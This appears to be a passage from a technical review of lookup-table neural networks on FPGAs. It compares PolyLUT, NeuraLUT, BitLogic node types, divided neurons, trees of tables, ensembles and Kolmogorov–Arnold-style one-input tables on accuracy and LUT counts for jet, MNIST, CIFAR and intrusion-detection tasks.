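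Xie (2026) proved in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* that, as the number of inputs n grows, the number of threshold functions approaches twice the number of ways to choose n items from 2^n − 1. Specifying one of these functions takes about n² − log₂(n!) + 1 bits, while a full table holds 2^n bits. Xie's formula for the number of functions is still nine times too high at six inputs, but it is very close to an upper limit known since the 1960s. By that limit, a threshold neuron with 12 inputs can compute at most about 2^116 of the 2^4,096 possible functions.

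If a table is known to come from a weighted sum, a few well-chosen entries determine all the rest. Martin Anthony proved that, for a neuron with n inputs, 2n or fewer entries are enough on average, and Xie showed that the average approaches 2n as n grows. With 12 inputs, an average of at most 24 entries therefore determines the whole table of 4,096. In a table without this restriction, entries that the training data never address can't be inferred from the others.

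A weighted sum is still restricted when its inputs have several bits each. It can only rise or only fall as one input rises, so it cannot test whether a measurement lies between 0.25 and 0.75, or whether two measurements fall in the same quarter of their range. A table with two-bit inputs can perform both tests.

### Richer functions in tables of the same size

A table's size depends only on its number of input and output bits, so designers can train a more flexible function than a weighted sum and tabulate that instead. *PolyLUT* (Andronic and Constantinides, 2023) adds products of the inputs to the sum, up to a chosen degree D. With two inputs and degree two, the terms are 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², each with its own weight. The x₁x₂ term makes it possible to compute XOR, which a weighted sum alone cannot do: x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − 0.5 is positive when exactly one input is on and negative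 otherwise. Computing these products on the chip would require extra multipliers, but with a table, software does the multiplication once, when it writes the entries.

With degree one, PolyLUT is the same as LogicNets. A neuron with F inputs and degree D has (F + D)! / (F! × D!) weights, and this number grows quickly if the designer raises F and D together.

*NeuraLUT* (Andronic and Constantinides, 2024) puts a small dense network inside each table. Only the signals entering and leaving the table need coarse values, so the hidden network can use full precision. Two hidden ReLU units are enough for XOR, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four addresses. Several layers inside every neuron make the whole network deep and hard to train. Skip connections reduce this problem by carrying a layer's input past the next layers and adding it to their output, and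 their effect is also stored in the table.

For a neuron with six two-bit inputs, the table has 4,096 entries whichever function produced it. The methods differ in how many numbers they train (leaving out normalisation):

| What training adjusts | Numbers per neuron |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum (LogicNets) | 7 |
| Polynomial of degree 2 | 28 |
| Polynomial of degree 4 | 210 |
| Dense network of four layers, 16 units wide, with skip connections | 802 |
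| The table entries themselves | 4,096 per output bit |

The worst-case formula gives the same LUT count for all of these, but the counts after synthesis can differ because a table with more complicated contents simplifies less. Both papers report that richer neurons took somewhat more physical LUTs in the same network. When a table fits into a single physical LUT, it can't be simplified further, so a richer function takes no extra LUTs.

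### Gains over LogicNets

In the cleanest test in the PolyLUT paper, Andronic and Constantinides trained a five-layer jet classifier with four three-bit inputs per neuron, using polynomial degrees from one to six, and then removed hidden layers one at a time. Going from degree one to two helped consistently, while higher degrees brought smaller and less regular gains. A two-layer network of degree three scored 71.79%, about the same as the 71.78% of a four-layer network of ordinary neurons, but it used 2.69 times fewer LUTs and had 2.29 times lower latency. Richer neurons can therefore replace layers, as one would expect, since ordinary neurons can also compute XOR if they have a second layer.

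NeuraLUT's main test used MNIST networks with fixed wiring limits and table sizes, each trained with ten random seeds. Every version with hidden networks was more accurate than the version with weighted sums. Deepening the hidden networks from three layers to four raised accuracy further, but only with skip connections. Hidden networks helped most when the overall network was small. When Andronic and Constantinides cut its hidden layers from five (256, 100, 100, 100 and 100 tables) to three (200, 64 and 64), the error rose by 4.81 percentage points with weighted sums and by 2.18 with hidden networks. In a toy problem with two interlocking semicircles, the hidden networks found a good solution with every seed, while the polynomials sometimes did worse than weighted sums.

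The papers also compare finished circuits with published ones:

| Task | Method | Accuracy | LUTs | Latency (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jets, lower accuracy | LogicNets | 72% | 37,931 | 13 |
| Jets, lower accuracy | PolyLUT | 72% | 12,436 | 5 |
| Jets, lower accuracy | NeuraLUT | 72% | 4,684 | 3 |
| Jets, higher accuracy | PolyLUT | 75% | 236,541 | 21 |
| Jets, higher accuracy | NeuraLUT | 75% | 92,357 | 14 |
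| MNIST | PolyLUT | 96% | 70,673 | 16 |
| MNIST | NeuraLUT | 96% | 54,798 | 12 |
| Intrusion | LogicNets | 91% | 15,949 | 13 |
| Intrusion | PolyLUT | 92% | 3,336 | 9 |

The function inside the neuron doesn't explain all of these savings. The table uses the large LogicNets jet network, modelled at 303,285 LUTs. In PolyLUT's own test, a four-layer network of ordinary neurons matched the LogicNets network's accuracy with at most 133 neurons, or about 34,000 modelled LUTs. The published baseline was therefore easy to beat even without polynomials. According to both papers, newer LogicNets results are available online.

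The intrusion networks differ even more. First-layer neurons in PolyLUT's version take one-bit signals, so each has a seven-bit address and needs 6 modelled LUTs. With the two-bit signals of the LogicNets network, each would need 682. In the more accurate pair of jet networks, most NeuraLUT tables have 12 address bits and most PolyLUT tables have 15, which gives the PolyLUT tables eight times as many entries. The comparison can't establish whether the richer function made the smaller tables good enough, though it may have.

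The randomly wired networks of Lou and colleagues allow a fairer comparison because they keep the table sizes equal. In these networks, replacing weighted sums with degree-two polynomials raised accuracy by 1.7 points on MNIST, 3.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 to 0.5 on jets. All such results are somewhat uncertain because the wiring is random. In *PolyLUT*, an extended version of the 2023 paper, Andronic, Li and Constantinides (2025) warn that networks with fixed random wiring depend heavily on the seed.

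### Training the entries themselves

A directly trained table has one adjustable number per entry and can represent every function of its inputs. LightLUT, one of the methods in BitLogic, treats the values on the input pins as probabilities during training. If two pins carry 0.9 and 0.2, address 10 gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, address 11 gets 0.18, address 00 gets 0.08 and address 01 gets 0.02. The output is the weighted average of the four entries.

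WARP, another of the methods, uses just as many numbers but attaches them to products of inputs instead of addresses. It codes each bit as −1 or +1 and writes a two-input table as c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₁x₂. XOR is −x₁x₂, which uses only the last term, while AND is (−1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂) / 2, which uses all four. Changing one of these coefficients alters every entry in the table, whereas changing a LightLUT number alters only one. PolyLUT belongs to the same family when its inputs have one bit each, and a polynomial of degree D then keeps only the products of up to D inputs.

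Logic gate networks can also represent every function of their inputs, but each node needs one number per possible function, which limits nodes to two inputs. With four inputs, a node would need 65,536 numbers instead of the 16 it needs with two, and a layer of 8,000 nodes would need 524 million. Training the table entries directly would take 128,000 numbers for the same four-input layer.

Even at two inputs, most of these numbers are redundant. A node that is half XOR and half XNOR outputs 0.5 whatever its inputs, and so does a node that is half "always 1" and half "always 0". The two nodes behave identically during training but become different gates after rounding. Despite this redundancy, Petersen and colleagues found that the full set of 16 gates did better than smaller sets in every setting they tried.

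### The BitLogic node comparison

Bührer and colleagues compared these options on MNIST with the same setup as in their comparison of two, four and six inputs. All nodes have four one-bit inputs except the logic gates, which have two. The third column comes from their reported parameter totals, after subtracting the parameters used for wiring. The hardware columns again cover only the table layers.

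| Node | Trained as | Numbers per node | 8,000 nodes per layer | 16,000 | 32,000 | Gates at 8,000 | LUTs at 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightLUT, averaged | Free table | 16 | 91.14% | 94.82% | 97.11% | 60,649 | 15,242 |
| LightLUT, rounded | Free table | 16 | 91.04% | 94.62% | 96.94% | 61,600 | 15,284 |
| Differentiable weightless | Free table | 16 | 90.77% | 94.50% | 96.94% | 60,869 | 15,223 |
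| WARP | Free table | 16 | 91.03% | 94.67% | 96.88% | 65,542 | 15,314 |
| PolyLUT | Polynomial | 35 | 90.97% | 94.09% | 96.53% | 37,264 | 12,358 |
| NeuraLUT | Dense network | 49 | 90.63% | 93.73% | 96.22% | 34,956 | 12,064 |
| Linear | Weighted sum | 5 | 90.17% | 93.39% | 95.84% | 33,626 | 11,404 |
| Logic gate (two inputs) | Choice of 16 | 16 | 84.78% | 89.21% | 93.53% | 12,441 | 7,138 |

At the largest width, the four free-table versions are within 0.23 points of each other, too close to rank with 10,000 test images. Bührer and colleagues conclude that the choice among such methods matters much less than the literature suggests. The weighted sum is 1.27 points behind the best free table, although it can produce only 1,882 of the 65,536 functions.

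PolyLUT and NeuraLUT fall in between, and limited expressiveness is unlikely to be the reason. PolyLUT's 35 coefficients correspond to a polynomial of degree three, which on four one-bit inputs can produce every function except parity (whether the number of ones is odd) and its opposite. NeuraLUT's 49 numbers correspond to eight hidden units. If these are ReLUs, as in the original design, they are enough for any four-input table, because one unit can single out one address and either the 1s or the 0s occupy at most eight of the 16 addresses. Both methods could therefore have produced practically any table that the free methods found, so the remaining gap must come from training.

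The results from the retrained CIFAR-10 networks also suggest this. With 64,000 nodes per layer and the same random wiring and pixel encoding, PolyLUT scored 53.0% and NeuraLUT scored 47.3%.

The gate counts give some idea of what training put into the tables. Polynomial tables took only 11% more gates than weighted-sum tables, even though polynomials can produce nearly any table. Free tables took about 80% more gates than weighted-sum tables. Gradient descent on a polynomial or a small network seems to produce fairly simple functions. The extra complexity of the free tables may be partly useful and partly accidental, since each entry starts at a random value and training may barely change the entries that the data seldom address.

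Simpler tables need fewer gates, so comparing networks of equal width favors the free tables. If hardware grows in proportion to width, the widest linear network needs about 134,500 gates for its two layers. A free-table network with as many gates would have about 17,700 nodes per layer, and interpolation between the measured widths puts its accuracy near 95.2%, below the linear network's 95.8%. With the counting stage included, the linear network needs about 371,000 gates. A free-table network of that size would have 24,800 nodes per layer and an accuracy of about 96.3%, above the linear network's. On this evidence, less restricted tables bring at most a small advantage for the same chip area.

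### Expressiveness and the number of inputs

A node with four inputs can compute more functions than a node with two, so the benefit of the extra inputs could in principle come from the larger set of functions. The linear node helps to separate the effect of more inputs from the effect of more functions, because it has four inputs but cannot compute XOR-like functions.

| Step | Gain at 8,000 nodes per layer | Gain at 32,000 |
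|---|---|---|
| From a free two-input table to a four-input weighted sum | 5.5 points | 2.1 points |
| From a four-input weighted sum to a free four-input table | 1.0 points | 1.3 points |

Thus a neuron that can only add up evidence from its inputs still gets most of the gain from extra inputs. The first step shrinks as the layers get wider, which fits the idea that having many tables can make up for having few inputs per table. The second step doesn't shrink, so extra width apparently does little to make up for functions that the nodes cannot compute.

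The results on CIFAR-10 are less clear. At 64,000 nodes per layer, the four-input polynomials beat two-input logic gates by only 1.3 points, and the four-input hidden networks did 4.4 points worse than the gates. The gates used three thresholds to encode each colour value, while the other two methods used a two-bit binary code, so the number of inputs per node is not the only difference. Still, extra inputs evidently help only if training can make use of them.

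The share of possible functions that a neuron can produce is a poor predictor of accuracy. Each neuron in Lou and colleagues' networks had 12 address bits, so a weighted sum with a threshold could produce at most 2^116 of the 2^4,096 possible functions, a far smaller share than the 1,882 of 65,536 for four bits. Yet using polynomials instead raised accuracy on MNIST by only 1.7 points, not much more than the 1.3-point difference between linear and free tables in BitLogic. Most of the functions a weighted sum misses are practically random tables that no classifier needs. Polynomials added more on CIFAR-10, 3.8 points, which suggests that harder tasks need more of the missing functions.

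## Building wider neurons from several small tables

A richer function makes better use of a table's address bits, but the neuron still reads the same few signals. To read more signals without one very large table, designers divide the inputs among several small tables and combine the results. *PolyLUT-Add* (Lou, Rademacher and colleagues, 2024) does this inside each neuron, replacing one wide PolyLUT neuron with *A* sub-neurons of *F* inputs each. Another table then adds the *A* results and applies the activation function.

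A single table for all A × F inputs would have 2^(βFA) entries. The divided neuron has

A × 2^(βF) + 2^(A(β+1)).

The first term counts the entries in the sub-neurons' tables, and the second counts the entries in the table that adds their outputs. The adding table takes β + 1 bits from each sub-neuron because a partial sum can be negative and so needs one more bit than a ReLU output.

With two-bit signals and two sub-neurons of six inputs each, a single table covering all twelve inputs would need 2^24 = 16,777,216 entries. The divided neuron needs 2 × 4,096 + 64 = 8,256. The worst-case formula gives 699,050 LUTs for the single table and 512 for the divided neuron. An ordinary neuron with six two-bit inputs takes 170 LUTs, so doubling the inputs triples the hardware. The hardware would only double if the sub-neurons' outputs didn't need the extra bit.

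The exponential growth returns if the number of sub-neurons, A, gets large. At two bits per signal, the adding table has 64 entries for two sub-neurons, 4,096 for four and 262,144 for six. Guo considers this a remaining weakness of the method. Lou and colleagues tested only two and three sub-neurons and suggest a tree of adders for four or more.

### What a divided neuron can no longer compute

A neuron that computes a weighted sum of twelve inputs can be split into two six-input tables whose outputs are added. This loses only precision, because the partial sums have to be rounded to three bits. Splitting a polynomial neuron also loses terms. A degree-two polynomial in twelve inputs has 91 terms, but two such polynomials, each in six of the inputs, have only 55 distinct terms in total. The missing 36 are the products of an input from one group with an input from the other.

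The same limit applies whatever the tables contain. Each group of inputs has 4,096 possible combinations, but its table can output only eight different values, so the adding table receives the same value for many different combinations. The three tables together hold 24,704 bits, so they can produce at most 2^24,704 of the 2^33,554,432 functions that a single table could.

How much this matters depends on the function. For example, 16 one-bit inputs can be split into four groups of four, with one small table per group and a second-stage table that reads their outputs. To compute the parity of all 16 inputs, each small table only has to output one bit, the parity of its four inputs, so the second-stage table has four address bits.

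Computing majority (whether at least nine inputs are on) requires the exact number of inputs that are on in each group. Suppose a first-stage table gave the same output for counts of 2 and 3. If six of the other twelve inputs are on, the totals are 8 and 9. Only the second is a majority, but the second-stage table would receive the same address for both. The same argument works for any two counts. Each group has five possible counts, from 0 to 4, so it must pass on three bits, and the four groups together give the second-stage table a 12-bit address.

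| | Bits per group | Total entries | Modelled LUTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any function, one table | – | 65,536 | 1,365 |
| Parity, two stages | 1 | 80 | 5 |
| Majority, two stages | 3 | 4,160 | 97 |
| Majority, three stages | 3 | 448 | 25 |

The three-stage version adds the counts in pairs. Two tables, each with six address bits, produce counts from 0 to 8, and a final table with eight address bits compares their total with nine.

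These figures assume that the second-stage table can implement any function. In PolyLUT-Add, it implements only an addition followed by an activation function. With a one-bit output, that amounts to comparing a sum with a threshold, which is enough to compute majority but not parity, however precise the group outputs are. Parity fails by the same cancellation argument that applies to counting table outputs for each class. In *NeuraLUT-Assemble*, Andronic and Constantinides (2025) similarly argue that a table used only for adding wastes much of its capacity.

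### Results for PolyLUT-Add

Adding a second six-input sub-neuron to every neuron of a weighted-sum MNIST network raised accuracy from 93.8% to 96.5%, while a third added only 0.1 points. Even two sub-neurons per neuron did slightly better than single ten-input tables, which were too large for the chip. Networks with the wider neurons also did better than networks with twice as many layers or twice as many neurons per layer. After synthesis, however, the network with two sub-neurons per neuron used 3.7 times as many LUTs as the original.

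The method is more useful for making tables smaller. *Enhancing LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Inference through Architecture and Connectivity Optimization* reports results for retrained degree-two networks with random wiring, which allow a direct comparison. The input and entry columns describe a typical neuron.

| Task | Inputs × bits | Entries | Accuracy | LUTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, single table | 6 × 2 | 4,096 | 95.42% | 59,790 |
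| MNIST, two added tables | 8 × 2 | 576 | 95.87% | 13,890 |
| Smaller jets, single table | 4 × 3 | 4,096 | 71.98% | 12,855 |
| Smaller jets, two added tables | 4 × 3 | 384 | 71.90% | 1,197 |
| Larger jets, single table | 3 × 5 | 32,768 | 74.94% | 252,077 |
| Larger jets, two added tables | 4 × 5 | 6,144 | 74.98% | 49,766 |

The smaller jet networks are the best test of how dividing a neuron affects accuracy and circuit size, because both versions read four inputs per neuron. Dividing the inputs into two pairs removed all products between the pairs, but accuracy fell by only 0.08 points while the circuit shrank 10.7-fold. The worst-case formula gives a similar ratio, with 255 LUTs for the single table and 23 for the divided neuron. On this task, at least, the functions that only the larger table can compute seem to improve accuracy very little.

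On intrusion detection, adding a second sub-neuron raised accuracy from 89.3% to 91.6%. This gain is less certain because training on this dataset was so sensitive to the random seed that Lou and colleagues needed several attempts to get a good network.

### Trees of tables

Andronic and Constantinides let every table in the combined neuron learn its own function, including the tables that combine earlier outputs. They arrange the tables in a tree and train it as a whole. A 16-input neuron can use either five four-input tables in two levels or 15 two-input tables in four levels. The second tree has three times as many tables, but each is only the square root of the size, so with three-bit signals a table has 64 entries instead of 4,096. The worst-case formula gives 1,275 LUTs for the first tree and 45 for the second.

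In the jet experiment, replacing the four-input tables with two-input ones made the circuit 26 times smaller and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Extending the tree of two-input tables to 64 inputs and six levels made it more accurate than the tree of four-input tables, and it was still 3.4 times smaller.

Deep trees are harder to train. Andronic and Constantinides therefore apply an activation function only at the top of each tree and run skip connections from its inputs to its output. As in NeuraLUT, the tables incorporate these connections, which therefore need no extra hardware. Removing the skip connections reduced accuracy more in deeper trees. Replacing the learned choice of inputs with random wiring also reduced accuracy and made results vary more between seeds, though less so in the 64-input tree, which reads four times as many signals.

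Their MNIST network uses tables with six one-bit inputs, so each output bit fits into one physical LUT. Seven such tables can combine 36 inputs using 448 entries in total, whereas a single table would need about 69 billion. The network has 5,110 tables, uses 5,070 LUTs and reaches 97.9% accuracy.

Most of the trees' accuracy advantage over NeuraLUT seems to come from the wiring. In the retrained networks of *Enhancing LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Inference*, the trees were only 0.3 points more accurate on MNIST when both methods used random wiring. They used about a tenth as many LUTs as NeuraLUT, so the evidence that they save hardware is much stronger than the evidence that they improve accuracy by themselves. On CIFAR-10, the trees beat NeuraLUT by less than two points with random wiring, and their accuracy stayed below 47% with either kind of wiring.

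### Ensembles of small networks

In *AmigoLUT*, Weng, Andronic and colleagues (2024) keep the neurons narrow and combine whole networks instead. They train several small table networks for the same task and average their outputs, so hardware grows in proportion to the number of networks. According to a survey, *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs* (2026), simple averaging worked better than both bagging, in which each network trains on a random sample of the data, and AdaBoost, in which training for each new network emphasizes the examples that earlier ones got wrong.

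The survey reports a roughly tenfold saving over a single large network of equal accuracy, but the published circuits vary. The smallest ensemble that Sun and colleagues list for jets reaches 72.9% accuracy with 1,243 LUTs, while NeuraLUT's smaller network needs 4,684 for 72%. A larger ensemble reaches 74.4% with 42,742 LUTs, about half as many as NeuraLUT uses for 75%. Andronic and Constantinides describe ensembling as effective for very weak models, which fits these results.

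An ensemble combines signals less freely than a wider neuron. Its members are not connected before the final average, so no table output depends on more of the input than it would in a single small network. Averaging reduces errors that the members make on different examples, but it cannot detect a pattern spread across inputs that no single member combines.

### One input per table

The inputs can be split until each table takes only one. A neuron with F inputs then has F tables of 2^β entries each, and an adder sums their outputs. The total, F × 2^β entries, grows only linearly with the number of inputs, although it still doubles with each added bit of precision. Sixteen six-bit inputs need 1,024 entries this way, compared with 2^96 in a single table.

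This structure comes from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which have a learned one-variable function on every connection and only addition at the neurons. They are named after a theorem that represents functions of many variables using one-variable functions and addition. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026) explains that the theorem's construction has two stages of summation, and that a network repeats this construction through its layers. In *KANELÉ*, each connection learns a smooth curve, which software turns into a table after training.

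With one-bit inputs, each such sum is just a weighted sum, because a two-entry table holds only a weight and a constant. One layer therefore cannot compute XOR. Adding a second layer makes XOR possible, because it can look up the sum of the two bits in a table that gives 1 only for a sum of 1. The 16-input functions work the same way. The first layer adds the bits, and a 32-entry table maps the five-bit count to parity or majority.

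Sun and colleagues showed that these layers can reproduce any ordinary dense layer apart from rounding. The table from input j to neuron i holds

wᵢⱼ × φ(xⱼ) + bᵢ/N,

where φ is the previous layer's activation function and N the number of inputs. Adding the N tables gives the weighted sum plus the bias. This removes the need for sparse wiring altogether, though adders take space too, and in practice both methods remove most connections to save hardware.

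*KANELÉ* drops a connection when its curve's values over the quantised inputs are small enough, which leaves the other terms of the sum unchanged. Pruning is also possible in networks whose tables address one another, although *KANELÉ* considers it practically impossible there. Logic shrinkage prunes such tables by averaging pairs of entries.

One-input tables are weak on one-bit inputs, because the first layer can then compute only a weighted sum. When Sun and colleagues used only one-input tables to estimate the angle of muons (a type of particle) from 350 detector bits, accuracy dropped considerably. They restored it by computing the first layers with ordinary arithmetic and using tables only at the output. This mixed network matched a purely arithmetic one while using about a quarter fewer LUTs.

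*KANELÉ*'s MNIST network also takes one-bit pixels as input. Its accuracy was 97.9% at full precision, but only 96.3% after quantisation and the heavy pruning needed to keep the adders small. The first layer alone has 48,608 connections before pruning.

*Lookup multivariate Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* takes an intermediate approach by storing functions of a few inputs instead of one. Its spline tables still need a few multiplications, so they are not complete truth tables. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks of this kind needed 1.6 to 2.1 times fewer arithmetic operations at equal accuracy.

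### Sizes compared with single tables

The jet task has two versions, CERNBox and OpenML, and accuracies are comparable only within the same version. The next table uses CERNBox, which is harder: networks usually score about a percentage point lower on it than on OpenML. HGQ-LUT is the method of Sun and colleagues.

| Design | How it combines tables | Jets | LUTs | MNIST | LUTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
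| PolyLUT (2023) | Single table per neuron | 75% | 236,541 | 96% | 70,673 |
| NeuraLUT | Single table per neuron | 75% | 92,357 | 96% | 54,798 |
| PolyLUT-Add | Sum in each neuron | 75% | 36,484 | 96% | 14,810 |
| AmigoLUT | Average of networks | 74.4% | 42,742 | 95.5% | 16,081 |
| NeuraLUT-Assemble | Trees | 74.9% | 8,819 | 97.9% | 5,070 |
| KANELÉ | Sum of one-input tables | 75.1% | 5,318 | 96.3% | 3,809 |
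| HGQ-LUT | Sum of one-input tables | 75.1% | 3,391 | – | – |

The jet figures for NeuraLUT-Assemble and KANELÉ include corrections by Sun and colleagues, whose own method competes with both. They found that both projects had used the test set to pick the best version of the network during training and had left out the circuit that clamps the inputs, which takes a few hundred LUTs. On OpenML, an unseeded shuffle in NeuraLUT-Assemble also meant that about 80% of the test samples had already appeared in training. A corrected rerun lowered its accuracy there from 76.0% to 75.5% and raised its size from 1,780 LUTs to 2,036. For KANELÉ, Sun and colleagues only added the estimated number of LUTs for clamping, so its reported accuracy may still be too high.

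Even with these corrections, the best designs use less than a tenth as many LUTs as NeuraLUT for about the same accuracy on the jet task. The designs also differ in wiring, precision and training, so their ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the structure.

Small tables can also be much quicker to train, because a one-input table needs only a tiny network to represent it during training. Sun and colleagues measured a training time of 0.8 milliseconds per batch of jets, compared with 164 milliseconds for NeuraLUT-Assemble. The networks differ in size, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

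### Reading a sum of tables

Splitting a neuron across several tables keeps each table short, but no single table contains the neuron's whole rule. Suppose two tables each output a whole number from −4 to 3, and the neuron is on when the sum is at least 1. A row that outputs 2 turns the neuron on only if the other table outputs −1 or more. Written without addition, the rule has six alternatives, from "the first table outputs at least −2 and the second outputs 3" to "the first outputs 3 and the second outputs at least −2". Each condition is itself a rule about that table's inputs. If every condition were an OR of ten ANDs, multiplying out the full rule would give up to 600 ANDs.

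An explanation can sometimes be much shorter if the reader accepts addition as part of it. Majority of 16 bits takes 11,440 ANDs of nine bits each as a sum of products, but it can also be described as checking whether at least nine of the bits are 1. This works because the count has an obvious meaning, which the partial sums in a trained network may not have.

One-input tables are the easiest to inspect because each can be drawn as a curve showing how much each input value contributes. *KANELÉ* includes a single-layer controller for a simulated two-legged runner, with 17 inputs and six outputs. The controller has at most 102 curves and achieved a higher average reward than a conventional network with two hidden layers and five times as many parameters. Networks with more layers are harder to interpret because the curves after the first layer take sums of earlier curves as inputs, and a reader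 must first work out what those sums represent.

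## Accuracy compared with dense networks

A lookup-table network can differ from a dense network in its wiring, signal precision, size and training. Most published comparisons change all four at once, so they show how much accuracy a particular circuit loses but not how much each difference contributes to the loss.

### Jets and intrusion detection

The three main LogicNets jet classifiers are 67.8%, 70.6% and 71.8% accurate and use 214, 14,428 and 37,931 LUTs, respectively. Umuroglu and colleagues compare the largest with an earlier classifier by Duarte and colleagues, which does ordinary arithmetic on 16-bit numbers and is 75% accurate. Pruning had left the earlier network 30% sparse, so it is not fully dense either. It uses about 88,000 LUTs and 1,000 arithmetic blocks and takes 50 nanoseconds per classification, compared with 13 for the LogicNets network. The two networks differ in wiring,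 precision, size and training.

Later results suggest that most of the 3.2-point gap came from these particular networks rather than the method. Lou and colleagues trained a LogicNets-type network to 74.5% accuracy and a NeuraLUT network to 74.9%, using random wiring but finer inputs.

The remaining gap is too small to interpret. NeuraLUT's score is for CERNBox, the harder version of the jet data. Umuroglu and colleagues say only that they follow Duarte and colleagues' formulation of the task, so the 75% baseline may not be strictly comparable.

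On intrusion detection, the sparse table network reaches 91.30% accuracy with 15,949 LUTs, while a dense binarised network by Murovič and Trost reaches 90.1% with about 51,000. This does not show that sparse wiring is better than dense wiring, because the networks also differ in precision. The table network uses two-bit signals and unrounded weights, while the binarised network uses one bit for each. The finer precision may have more than made up for the missing connections.

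The lead of 1.2 points is also small for a dataset on which results depend so heavily on the random seed.

### The effect of one-bit signals

Nazemi, Pasandi and Pedram (2018) measured the effect of activation precision separately in *NullaNet*, before converting anything to incomplete tables. They trained a dense MNIST network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, first with ReLU activations and then with neurons that output only +1 or −1. The wiring and layer sizes stayed the same, the weights remained real-valued, and the first layer still received greyscale pixels. They repeated the comparison with a small convolutional network.

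| Network | ReLU signals | One-bit signals | Loss (points) | Errors in 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, three hidden layers | 98.27% | 96.89% | 1.38 | 173 → 311 |
| Convolutional, two layers | 99.00% | 98.21% | 0.79 | 100 → 179 |

One-bit signals increase the number of errors by about 80% in both networks. The convolutional network loses fewer points of accuracy because it made fewer errors to begin with. Part of the loss may come from the straight-through estimator that one-bit signals require in training.

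Extra neurons can make up for low-precision signals. Nazemi and colleagues cite a network that used one-bit weights and signals and reached 99.04% accuracy on MNIST with three hidden layers of 4,096 neurons. A full-precision network needed only two hidden layers of 512 neurons to reach 99.13%.

### The effect of sparse wiring

An equally clean test of wiring is possible with ordinary neurons before they are converted to tables, but not with complete tables, because those of a dense layer would be too large to write. In jet classification, Lou and colleagues found that sparse wiring lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most of their networks.

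A rough comparison across papers suggests that sparse wiring lowers MNIST accuracy by about three percentage points when inputs are selected at random and about one when they are selected through training. Nazemi and colleagues' dense network with one-bit signals scores 96.89%. Lou and colleagues' LogicNets networks, with six two-bit inputs per neuron, average 93.8% with random wiring and reach 95.9% with trained wiring. The estimate is rough because the networks also differ in ways that favour each side, such as the sparse networks' finer internal signals and the dense network's finer input pixels.

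In *LILogic Net*, Fojcik and colleagues trained a single layer of 8,000 two-input gates on CIFAR-10, with either fixed wiring or wiring learned from 32 candidates per input. This controlled test varies which wires the network uses, but not how many each gate has.

| Thresholds per colour value | Fixed wiring | Learned wiring |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.18% | 51.86% |
| 7 | 44.08% | 52.27% |

Learned wiring raises accuracy by about eight points without adding gates or inputs. Increasing the thresholds from four to seven changes accuracy by less than half a point, hardly more than the variation between runs. On this task, a sparse network's accuracy deficit can depend far more on which inputs it uses than on how finely they are encoded.

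### Gate networks and dense networks on the same inputs

Brändle and colleagues' *From MNIST to ImageNet* compares gate networks with dense networks given the same input bits. The gate networks have six layers of 64,000 two-input gates each. The dense networks have three hidden layers of 256, 512 or 1,024 neurons, with real-valued weights and signals. For CIFAR images, three thresholds per colour value produce 9,216 input bits. At that size, the largest dense network has about 11.5 million weights, while the gate network has 768,000 connections.

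The result depends heavily on the temperature, τ, a training setting that divides the class counts before the softmax turns them into probabilities. If the correct class leads by 50 ones out of a possible 6,400, τ = 1 makes the runner-up's probability practically zero, so the example has almost no further effect on the gates. With τ = 30, the runner-up is still about a fifth as probable as the leader, and the example keeps adjusting the gates. τ has no direct effect in the finished circuit, because dividing every count by the same number doesn't change which is largest.

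| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, τ = 1 | 92.21% | 37.82% | 11.40% |
| Gates, τ = 3 | 94.72% | 45.27% | 17.48% |
| Gates, τ = 10 | 97.90% | 49.88% | 22.27% |
| Gates, τ = 30 | 98.31% | 53.56% | 22.89% |
| Gates, τ = 100 | 97.68% | 54.72% | 17.14% |
| Largest dense network | 97.44% | 49.87% | 22.77% |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, changing τ alone shifts accuracy by 17 points, far more than the difference between the gate network and the dense one. At its best setting, the gate network is more accurate than the dense one on all three datasets.

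The comparison favors the gates, however, because the table reports five settings for them and only one for the dense network. The dense network also trained without augmentation (altered copies of the training images) and without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to prevent overfitting. When Brändle and colleagues applied dropout to the outputs of the gate network, its CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 50.9% to as much as 53.0%, so dropout might have helped the dense network too.

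On MNIST, both kinds of network were trained on grey pixels and tested on pixels rounded to one bit. When tested on grey pixels instead, the largest dense network scores 98.27%, level with the best gate network. Rounding matters much more on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, where it lowers the dense network's accuracy from 89.0% to 77.7%. The gate network scores 88.9% on grey pixels before conversion, and the finished circuit scores 78.4% on rounded pixels. Most of the loss on this dataset therefore seems to come from rounding the input, not from the gates.

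### Differences between tasks

Bührer and colleagues trained their best two-layer configuration on four datasets. It uses four-input tables, wiring learned from 16 candidates per input, and four quantile thresholds per pixel or colour value. The last row of the next table gives results for Brändle and colleagues' largest dense network, which takes grey pixels as input for the first two datasets and bits from three thresholds for the colour images.

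| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tables per layer | 88.94% | 78.38% | 38.93% | 10.19% |
| 16,000 tables per layer | 95.05% | 85.90% | 49.22% | 14.06% |
| 64,000 tables per layer | 97.84% | 89.16% | 58.06% | 18.82% |
| Dense, 1,024 neurons per layer | 98.27% | 89.01% | 49.87% | 22.77% |

On the two greyscale datasets, the widest table network is about as accurate as the dense one. Its eight-point lead on CIFAR-10 is less meaningful because Bührer and colleagues augmented the CIFAR images with random flips and crops. On CIFAR-100, the table network is four points behind despite this advantage.

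The narrow layers account for part of the shortfall on colour images. Widening them from 16,000 to 64,000 tables raises accuracy by 2.8 points on MNIST, 8.8 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on CIFAR-100, so accuracy had not levelled off on either colour dataset.

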